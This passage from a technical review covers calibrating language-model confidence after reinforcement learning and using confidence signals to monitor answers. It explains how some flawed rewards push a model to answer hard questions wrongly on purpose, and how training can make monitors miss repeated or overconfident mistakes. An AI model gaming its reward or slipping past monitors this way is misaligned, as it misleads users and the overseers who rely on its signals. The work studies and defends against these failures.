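This proof holds the model's accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration error, so it counts the change in confidence but not the change in accuracy. Suppose right responses have a confidence of 0.95, wrong ones have 0.85, and half of the responses are right. Average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 too high. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.91 but the gap shrinks to 0.31. Replacing a wrong response with a right one can't widen the gap, because it adds 1 to the count of right answers and at most 1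 to the total confidence. The conflict that Ma and colleagues derive arises only when training compares the new confidence with the old accuracy.

RLCR can still interfere with learning because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. For example, in a group of eight answers, six right answers and one wrong answer might have a confidence of 0.9, while another right answer has 0.1. The rewards are 0.99 for each of the six, −0.81 for the wrong answer and 0.19 for the low-confidence right answer, with a mean of 0.67. The low-confidence answer's reward is well below the mean, so training makes its reasoning less likely even though the reasoning was correct.

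DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, avoids this by using two advantages. Correctness alone determines the advantage of the reasoning and the answer. The tokens that state the confidence have their own reward,

−|stated confidence − target|,

where the target is λ × (the group's accuracy) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, otherwise 0). The group's accuracy is a less noisy guide than a single right or wrong answer. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, using stated confidence.

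| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO reduced ECE from 0.435, its value before this training, to 0.128. RLCR achieves nearly all of that reduction, so DCPO's advantage over RLCR is in accuracy and ranking. On MATH-500, for example, DCPO had an AUROC of 0.861, against 0.782 for RLCR. ECE is also misleading in the GRPO row. Stated confidence looks better calibrated after GRPO because accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, but its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

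RLCR's loss of accuracy on mathematics is uncertain because it depends on which GRPO score is used. The GRPO model scored 60.4% in the evaluation of token probabilities and 57.4% in the evaluation of stated confidence. The second score is the like-for-like comparison, and RLCR is less than one point below it. RLCR scored higher than GRPO on three of the five test sets and lower on the two small AIME sets. The evidence of a loss is stronger in programming, where RLCR scored 1.3 to 5.3 points below GRPO on all three tests, while DCPO stayed within a point of GRPO.

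Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards can favour accuracy and honesty together. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that the two goals are compatible at the optimum if and only if

f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) = g′(c) ÷ c ≤ 0 for every c,

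and a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes, because both ratios equal −2 and both rewards are zero at zero confidence.

Small changes to the reward can break the condition. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward on hard questions by answering them wrongly. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward creates the same incentive below about p = 0.65. The table shows how the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed on medium-difficulty questions in three datasets.

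| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with sources removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| RLCR | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% |

By the end of training with a flawed reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. RLCR lowered this model's accuracy by at most about two points on any dataset or difficulty level. The hybrid satisfies the condition, but the condition concerns only the optimum, and accuracy on DeepMath still fell by 17 points.

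The choice of optimizer may explain part of the disagreement about RLCR. Tan and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, while Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with it. Suppose every answer in a group is right and the stated confidences are 0.90 or 0.95, which give RLCR rewards of 0.99 and 0.9975. The division turns this tiny difference into full-sized advantages that also apply to the reasoning tokens, so training changes the reasoning for no good reason. This explanation is untested, but leaving out the division is easy to try.

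Tan and colleagues also object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model gets a question right 70% of the time but can't tell which rollouts are right. The target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Reporting 0.85 gives an average difference from the target of 0.15, while reporting the true rate of 0.70 gives 0.21, so the reward favours overconfidence. Squaring the difference would solve this, because the average squared difference is smallest when the model reports the average target, which is 0.70. The experiments don't rule out RLCR or DCPO. RLCR without the division is a sensible default, and DCPO's separation of the two advantages is the next step if accuracy suffers.

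### Training the stated number or the answers themselves

The same reinforcement learning can severely degrade one confidence signal and barely change another. The table shows AUROC before and after training that rewards only correctness.

| Study | Model and questions | Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.47 |
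| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Token probability | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* | Llama-3.1-8B, four sets of factual questions | Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B, same questions | Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Same | Mistral-7B, same questions | Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.75 |

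Stated confidence was poor from the start and ended close to chance. Token probability lost a little of its ability to rank answers, and semantic entropy lost almost none. The training runs were fairly short (10,000 questions for semantic entropy), so a longer run could do more harm.

RLCR and DCPO calibrate only the confidence number that the model writes. Neither rewards the model for keeping its sampled answers varied, since the expected RLCR reward is highest when the model always gives its most probable answer, and DCPO trains the answer on correctness alone. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, drew three answers to each question from models trained with RLCR and with RLVR. On a medical diagnosis dataset, 50% of the answers were distinct after RLCR and 62% after RLVR. On HotpotQA, the figures were 62% and 59%. RLCR therefore shouldn't be expected to help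 a monitor that relies on agreement between samples.

Puri and colleagues address the lack of variety by training the model to write several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average Brier penalty. On the medical questions, the model found 0.77 acceptable diagnoses per question, against 0.65 for three separate samples from the RLCR model, but its first answer was right less often (43% against 55%). The method therefore suits users who want a list of possibilities better than those who want a single answer.

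Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), from Yu and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and changes the answers. Each rollout earns its correctness reward plus

λ × (share of the other rollouts that agree with it) if it is right, or

λ × (share of the other rollouts that disagree with it) if it is wrong.

The reward is therefore higher when right answers agree with each other and when wrong answers differ. A model trained this way should give the same answer repeatedly when it is right and different answers when it is wrong, which is the pattern semantic entropy relies on.

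On HotpotQA without source paragraphs, semantic entropy from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.91 after CSR, compared with 0.81 after RLVR and 0.71 before either kind of training. ECE was 0.10 after CSR and 0.26 after RLVR. The average AUROC over four datasets also rose in all three model families, to between 0.80 and 0.87. Accuracy on HotpotQA was lower with CSR than with RLVR (27.0% against 30.8%), but the average difference over the four datasets stayed within two points.

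Raising λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training may cause some of this loss. If one rollout is right and all the others give different wrong answers, the right one gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets λ. Once λ exceeds 1, the reward therefore favours wrong answers on questions where right answers are rare. Capping λ at 1 would ensure that a right answer never gets a smaller reward than a wrong one.

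CSR's gain in ranking is more convincing than its gain in ECE. Yu and colleagues convert semantic entropy into a confidence with exp(−SE), but there is no particular reason to treat the result as a probability. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, for example, the confidence is 0.45, although 70% of them agree. When the researchers instead fitted a classifier on labelled data to convert agreement into confidence, the untrained Llama model and the CSR model had almost the same ECE (0.029 and 0.031). Labels can therefore correct the scale after training, but the CSR model still had the higher AUROC (0.79 against 0.75) because CSR made the samples themselves more informative.

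Yu and colleagues also report better results for CSR than for RLCR, but they measured RLCR's stated confidence in a single answer and CSR's semantic entropy over 16 samples. The comparison shows which complete system worked better, but not what RLCR does to semantic entropy.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Another problem with RLHF is that the reward model may favor expressions of confidence regardless of the response's quality. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding random confidence scores to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to a response with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the same response with a score of 0 to 3, even when people had rejected that response.

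This preference affects the trained model when it has to state its confidence during training. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO twice, using the same reward model. In one run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence score, and in the other none did. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model trained with these requests had an ECE of 0.222 and an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.173 and 0.58 for the other model.

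They propose two corrections, and neither needs to know which answers are right. PPO-M retrains the reward model on each response with a high and a low score attached, so that it learns to prefer the high score on preferred responses and the low score on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to between 0 and 1) before scoring the response, then adjusts the resulting score r:

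adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5).

A response that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if its confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if its confidence is 0.1. A response that scores 1 below the average loses 0.8 if its confidence is 0.9 and gains 0.8 if its confidence is 0.1.

Both corrections reduce overconfidence, but they do little to help the model give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. PPO-C lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.173 to 0.046, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. On TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.329, but AUROC also fell, from 0.59 to 0.52. One reason may be that PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the confidence s, so reward is highest when the model reports 1 if it expects an above-average score and 0 otherwise, rather than an intermediate value such as 0.7. The labels also reflect preferences, and people may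 prefer a well-written wrong answer. If a developer has even a modest set of questions with known answers, a proper scoring rule on those is a better target.

### Correcting the confidence of a finished model

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to restore calibration. The developer divides the log probabilities of the possible answers by a single number T, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a labelled sample. A few hundred questions are usually enough to fit this one parameter, and the model's weights stay the same. Temperature scaling largely restored calibration in the RLHF models of 2022.

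With two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change AUROC, because it raises all the odds to the same power and so preserves their order.

With more answers, the order can change a little. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.49, 0 and 0 on one question, and gives 0.72 to the top answer and equal probabilities to the other three on another. At a temperature of 2, the top answers get 0.505 and 0.48, so the order is reversed. But such changes depend on how the remaining probability is spread, so they can't separate two questions whose distributions are already the same.

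Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compare temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains the finished model to predict the correct option letter. This fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it restores some of the pressure towards accurate probabilities that preference training removed. They used 3,000 labelled questions and tested four models on similar questions and on a separate science test. The table gives ECE on the similar questions, then on the science test.

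| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On similar questions, fine-tuning calibrated every model better than temperature scaling did. On the science test, temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four, so the extra work of fine-tuning doesn't always improve calibration more on new material. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy a little and largely preserved the quality of the models' responses in conversation. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it could in principle restore a lost ranking, but Xiao and colleagues didn't measure discrimination.

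A variant that also trains on the text of the questions raised accuracy on similar questions much further, from 62% to 83% for the Llama model, but left a higher ECE of 0.090. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory that perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. Ordinary ECE has no such limit, because a model that is right 83% of the time could assign 0.83 to its chosen option on every question and have an ECE of zero. The remaining error therefore comes from the fine-tuning method, not from the accuracy itself.

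The base model's confidence can sometimes substitute for labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), which chooses the temperature so that the finished model's confidence matches the base model's on unlabelled questions where both models choose the same answer. If the base model is calibrated, its confidence in the shared answer estimates how often that answer is right. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence is about a different answer and tends to underestimate the finished model's accuracy, so including those questions would make the temperature too high and the finished model underconfident.

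DACA needs a well-calibrated base model, and the theory from Nakkiran and colleagues supports this assumption for direct answers but not for answers after long reasoning. The questions on which the two models agree are also likely to be easier than the rest, so a temperature that fits them may not fit the others. A developer can't detect this mismatch without some labels. DACA also still chooses a single temperature, so it has the same limits as ordinary temperature scaling when the model's confidence no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

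The letter probabilities that these repairs adjust are less useful in a reasoning model. Its reasoning usually contains the answer before the final answer is written, so the letter or number gets a probability close to 1. Damani and colleagues use this to explain why the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. The same signal had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence, so it would have been a good signal on those questions if labels had been used to correct its scale. On mathematics its AUROC was 0.52, which is close to chance, and correcting the scale would not have helped.

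When no available signal still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, the developer has to train a new one. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on labelled examples to predict whether the RLVR model's solutions were right. On mathematics it reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the RLVR model's stated confidence. On other subjects it reached only 0.55, so a developer who trains such a classifier needs labelled answers for each kind of question the system will answer.

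## Using confidence to monitor a model after reinforcement learning

A monitor reads a confidence signal for each answer and sends the doubtful ones to a person, a search engine or another model. When it misses a mistake, the operator usually sees nothing unusual. Reinforcement learning can make these misses more common by leading the model to give the same wrong answer in every sample, or by raising its confidence until no answer falls below the old threshold.

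### Semantic entropy and repeated mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2024 to detect mistakes that change from sample to sample, so it misses any mistake the model repeats in every sample.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder mistakes are to detect when a model repeats them. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called a mistake self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

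| Signal | Mistakes that vary | Mistakes repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy could hardly score better than chance on this test, because repeated mistakes have a semantic entropy of about zero by definition and right answers can't have one below zero. The decline in the other signals is more informative, because the definition of repeated mistakes doesn't force it.

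Mistakes that a model repeats across samples also matter more as models improve. In nine Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that mistakes that varied across samples became much rarer with model size, while repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on a reading-comprehension test. All these models had gone through post-training, so neither result shows whether reinforcement learning caused the repetition.

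### How much disagreement training removes

Liu compared models before and after post-training. Each model answered each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times, using up to 40 tokens per answer. The table shows how often all ten answers to a question fell into one group.

| Model family | Training | Questions with a single meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base → all post-training | 1.0% → 28.5% |
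| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | Base → SFT → DPO | 0.0% → 1.5% → 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | Base → SFT → DPO and RLVR | 0.0% → 0.0% → 0.5% |

The final Tulu 3 model went through both DPO and RLVR, yet its ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, compared with 9.5 for its base model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to remove disagreement among a model's answers. Liu attributes most of the loss of disagreement to DPO, based on the Mistral family. Qwen3 lost much more, but its developers haven't released the checkpoints that would show which stage caused the loss.

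Semantic entropy is zero on questions where all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Among these questions, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Semantic entropy can still be useful across the whole set, because an answer that scores zero may be more likely to be right than one with a high score. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 285 of 1,000 questions and gets 20% of those wrong, compared with 50% of the rest. It then makes sense to review the varied answers first. But the unanimous group contains 57 mistakes, and semantic entropy can't help locate them because every answer in the group scores zero.

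The 28.5% figure depends heavily on Liu's method of grouping answers by overlap in wording. On the same 200 questions, three entailment models, the kind of tool Farquhar and colleagues used, found a single meaning on only 6% to 9%. Raising the limit on each answer from 40 to 200 tokens also lowered the share, from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions.

Liu also grouped answers to 50 questions by meaning, using two unrelated embedding models. The answers to a question all fell into one group for 78% of the questions with one model and 92% with the other, but the numbers of groups per question were almost uncorrelated between the two models (0.03). Liu takes this as independent confirmation that answers have become uniform. The low correlation is a problem for monitoring, because which questions appear to lack disagreement depends heavily on the embedding model. Changes in writing style may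 also account for some of the difference from the base model. Post-training probably reduced disagreement in Qwen3-14B, but it is unclear by how much.

Token entropy can help on unanimous questions because it doesn't require samples to differ, but its AUROC of 0.60 there is only slightly better than chance (0.50). If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, flagging the fifth of answers with the highest entropy would catch about a quarter of the mistakes, compared with a fifth for random flagging.

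Token entropy works better on school mathematics, where withholding the half of the answers with the highest entropy raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the rest from 84.4% to 93.2%. But choosing which half to withhold by response length raised it to 96.0%. A developer should therefore compare any confidence signal with length, which is easy to measure.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's logits, the raw scores from which token probabilities are calculated. That calculation discards the overall level of the logits, which may carry information about uncertainty. The paper reports better detection of hallucinations where semantic entropy fails, but few commercial interfaces are likely to provide logits.

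### Tests on models trained with verifiable rewards

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the same Tulu 3 family on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. They measured confidence as the nth root of the answer's probability and counted the answers with confidence of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Right and confident | Wrong and confident | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
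|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Suppose a monitor releases every answer with a confidence of 0.95 or above. With the base model, it would release about 7% of the answers, of which 4% would be wrong. With the final model, it would release 28%, of which 13% would be wrong. SFT and DPO caused most of this deterioration, and RLVR added a little more.

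The paper's counts of confident mistakes don't match, so the size of the increase after post-training is uncertain. For the base Llama model on these two datasets, different analyses give 23, 38 and 63. The count increases after post-training in all of them.

The same Tulu 3 model kept nearly all the disagreement among its samples in Liu's test. The results are compatible because Liu grouped fairly long answers by wording, while Huang and colleagues measured token probabilities in answers of about three tokens. A developer who checked only whether the samples still varied would have missed the threefold rise in errors among confident answers.

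Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. They say they drew the samples for answers that were already confident and wrong, so the low figure probably reflects the mistakes that are hardest to detect. Semantic entropy did much better in tests on complete question sets. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, drew 32 samples per question from seven post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia and 0.66 on open-ended MMLU questions.

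Disagreement among a model's answers can also remain useful when the model reasons at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight model set-ups on mathematics, science and general knowledge, with eight answers per question. The set-ups included two Olmo 3 reasoning models, whose training ended with RLVR. The entropy over final answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every set-up. These answers were easy to group because they were numbers or option letters.

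Reasoning does make mistakes more alike. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off, which let Althoubi compare the two modes in the same weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to a question match:

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers a,

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them are a. If five wrong answers split 4 and 1, the result is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. On the MATH-500 problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 when the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned. It rose in all ten comparisons, and also in all nine that Althoubi could restrict to problems both modes found hard.

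With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement in this model fell from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four datasets. This drop is a reason to measure the monitor again whenever someone changes the reasoning setting, even if the weights stay the same. It doesn't justify switching reasoning off, because the model was still more accurate overall with reasoning on.

### One model trained three ways

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions from a larger reasoning model. The RL version learned through GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. The on-policy distillation version wrote its own solutions and was trained to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

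They measured confidence at each token as the average of −ln p over the 20 most likely next tokens. The average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities. With only four tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.5, while four equal probabilities give 1.4.

The table shows averages over four sets of problems. The AUROC column shows how well confidence before any reasoning predicts whether a majority vote will solve the problem. The other columns give the accuracy of a vote among 256 solutions and among only the most confident tenth of them.

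| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After RL, a monitor that sent low-confidence problems for extra checking would mostly choose the easier ones. Small test sets don't explain this, because the AUROC on the 500 problems of MATH-500 was only 0.255. Confidence is still informative, since reversing it would give an average AUROC of 0.680, higher than for any other version. A developer needs labelled problems to discover that the direction has changed.

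This confidence comes only from the first token the model is about to write, which in a worked solution is often a stock opening. A right-or-wrong reward provides no incentive to keep the probability of that opening in line with the problem's difficulty.

Confidence averaged over the completed solution was much more useful. Filtering by this average raised the RL version's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but lowered the SFT and distilled versions' accuracy by about five points. The SFT version was more accurate than the RL version without the filter, but the filtered RL version had the best result in the table.

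The gain from filtering shows that confidence can rank solutions to the same problem, but a monitor usually has to compare answers to different problems. Li and colleagues also plotted solutions to all the 2024 AIME problems together. The RL version's correct solutions mostly had high confidence, while many of its wrong ones had lower confidence. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the test has only 30 problems.

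Althoubi found no such gain from confidence. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Li and colleagues had far more samples and discarded 90% of them, which can change the winning answer much more often.

### Using confidence from only part of a solution

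Li and colleagues found that the relationship between confidence and correctness changes over the course of a solution. In the RL version, confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong solutions at first, then separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled version, confidence was initially higher for right solutions but later became higher for wrong ones.

Their method, PosConf, therefore averages confidence over only part of the solution:

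C = Σ w(t ÷ m) × cₜ ÷ Σ w(t ÷ m),

where cₜ is the confidence at token t, m is the length of the solution, and w is 1 inside a chosen interval and 0 outside it. The interval is the last 40% of the solution for the RL version and the first 60% for the distilled one.

For the RL version, this raised the accuracy of a vote among the most confident 5% from 60.1% to 63.5%, 6.1 points above the plain majority vote. With the most confident 10%, it added only half a point. The distilled version also improved, but was still more accurate without filtering.

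Li and colleagues use the same idea to stop unpromising solutions early. The final length isn't known at that point, so they estimate it from 32 earlier solutions to the same problem and ignore low confidence outside the interval. For the RL version, this avoids stopping a solution at the start, when low confidence doesn't yet mean much.

They chose the intervals on the 2024 AIME, which is also one of the four test sets. That doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since the RL version's score on that set fell with the top 5%. Most of the average gain came from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 30% to 44%, or about four more problems out of 30.

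The larger limitation is that every test used mathematics and every version came from one 7-billion-parameter model. A three-word factual answer, for example, has no long final stretch to average over. Li and colleagues also trained the RL version with a small KL penalty and entropy bonus, so a run without them might produce a different pattern. Copying the 40% interval to another model without testing it would be unwise.

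### Access to token probabilities

A developer who runs an open-weight model can read all of these signals. With a commercial model, the developer can use only those the company's interface returns. In 2025, OpenAI didn't return token probabilities for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's interface had no option for them, so Liu's statement that both companies' interfaces provide them is too broad to plan around. Access can change with any release, but a developer can check it by sending a test request to the exact model, with the reasoning setting they plan to use.

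Interfaces that provide probabilities often return them only for the most likely tokens. In one experiment, Liu used the ten most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, which understates uncertainty when many other tokens are plausible. PosConf needs probabilities throughout the reasoning, so it won't work with a model whose reasoning is hidden.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, need only two probabilities. Their signal is a variant of P(True) that compares the probabilities of two possible replies:

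confidence = p(Yes) ÷ (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. For classification questions, the method instead rescales the probabilities of the allowed labels. In five released models, these two signals had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 over seven tasks, but an average ECE of 0.11 to 0.26. The ranking was therefore useful even though the values were often wrong.

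Xie and colleagues also used confidence to decide when to look up supporting text for trivia questions. Looking up text for the 58% of questions selected this way gave 95% of the available improvement in accuracy, while a random 58% would be expected to give about 58%.

If an interface returns only text, the developer can sample several answers and measure their agreement or compute discrete semantic entropy. The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, but after ordinary RLVR, stated confidence was close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers in several of the tests by Damani and colleagues and by Ma, Wen and colleagues.

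### Choosing a signal

The best signal depends on the task and on when the monitor has to decide. The table gives a starting point for testing.

| Decision | Signal to test first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to check a short factual answer | Semantic entropy, or the probability of "Yes" | Misconceptions that the model repeats |
| Whether to check a number or option letter reached by reasoning | Agreement among final answers | Wrong answers that coincide |
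| Which of many long solutions to keep | Confidence over the later part of each solution | The useful part may change with training |
| Whether a problem needs extra help before the model starts | None without labelled examples | Training can reverse the signal |

Combining several signals may add little. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on MATH-500. On the four other datasets, its average gain in AUROC over agreement alone was 0.000.

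### When an old threshold stops raising alarms

In this invented example, a monitor flags every answer with a confidence below 0.70, a threshold a developer chose when the model was well calibrated. Further reinforcement learning makes the odds implied by each confidence seven times as large and raises accuracy from 75% to 80%. Each row describes 200 answers.

| Confidence before | Mistakes before | Confidence after | Mistakes after |
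|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90 | 0.90 | 70 |
| 0.65 | 70 | 0.93 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 0.98 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 10 |

Before training, the monitor flagged 400 answers and caught 160 of the 250 mistakes. Of the 600 answers it released, 15% were wrong. After training, every confidence was at least 0.90, so the monitor flagged nothing and released all 200 mistakes. The model made fewer mistakes, but 20% of the answers users saw were wrong, up from 15%.

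An operator could easily mistake the missing alarms for a sign that the model is making fewer mistakes. The confidence still ranks the five groups correctly, so a new threshold fixes the problem. With a threshold of 0.94, the monitor again flags 400 answers and catches 125 of the 200 mistakes, leaving 12.5% of the released answers wrong.

The developer should refit the threshold on labelled answers for every new checkpoint and after any change to the prompt, the sampling temperature or the reasoning mode. Althoubi found that a combination of signals fitted on Google's Gemma 3 models had an ECE of 0.34 when applied to Olmo 3, compared with 0.10 for one fitted on Olmo 3 itself. This comparison is between two model families, which differ more than two checkpoints usually do.

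Flagging a fixed share of answers, such as the least confident 40%, is a reasonable stopgap until labels are available. It keeps the reviewers' workload steady but doesn't control how many mistakes they miss. It also fails when too many answers tie in confidence. If all ten samples agree on 80% of questions, only the other 20% rank as less confident, so half of the flagged answers would have to be picked at random from the unanimous group.

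### Auditing the answers that pass

Reviewers normally see only the answers the monitor flags, so they never learn about the mistakes it misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers solves this and also provides the labels for high-confidence answers needed to set a new threshold.

The audited sample has to be fairly large. In the example, the share of mistakes among released answers rose from 15% to 20%. An audit of 100 answers would find about 20 mistakes instead of 15, a difference that chance could easily explain. An audit of 400 would find about 80 instead of 60, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. The disappearance of alarms would be obvious much sooner, so the operator should track the alarm rate and investigate any sudden fall.

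Rare mistakes are even harder to measure. If an audit of 100 unflagged answers finds no mistakes, the true rate could still be about 3%. If one kind of mistake would be especially harmful, the operator should audit more answers on topics where it could occur instead of sampling all topics equally.

### Adding a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence

A confidence threshold can't separate a model's mistakes from its right answers when the model is equally confident in both. Asking the same model to think again doesn't help much either. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies, including asking the model to admit uncertainty, having it check its answer, and taking a vote among several samples. These removed at most about 8% of the confident mistakes while keeping at least 97% of the confident right answers.

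The most reliable second check uses outside evidence, which can come from running the code, redoing the calculation or finding the fact in a trusted source. If none is available, another model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake every time. Some of that difference must come from the Llama model's greater size, and two models with similar training data or the same teacher would probably share more mistakes.

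Tan and colleagues built a detector on this finding. They gave the first model's answer to another model, trained a classifier on the second model's internal activations, and combined its score with that of a classifier on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model,

with λ chosen on labelled data. On repeated mistakes by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with Llama-3.1-70B as the second model. Even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.85. The method needs labels and access to both models' activations. A simpler version is to ask another model the same question and flag any disagreement.

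In the invented example, the refitted monitor releases 600 answers, of which 75 are wrong. Suppose a second model disagrees with 60% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. Flagging those disagreements would catch 45 more mistakes, along with 42 right answers, and leave 30 mistakes among the 513 answers that reach users. The error rate would fall from 12.5% to about 6%, but 87 more answers would need review.

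### Perplexity as a limit on frontier models

OpenAI has proposed using token probabilities to monitor progress across the AI industry. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

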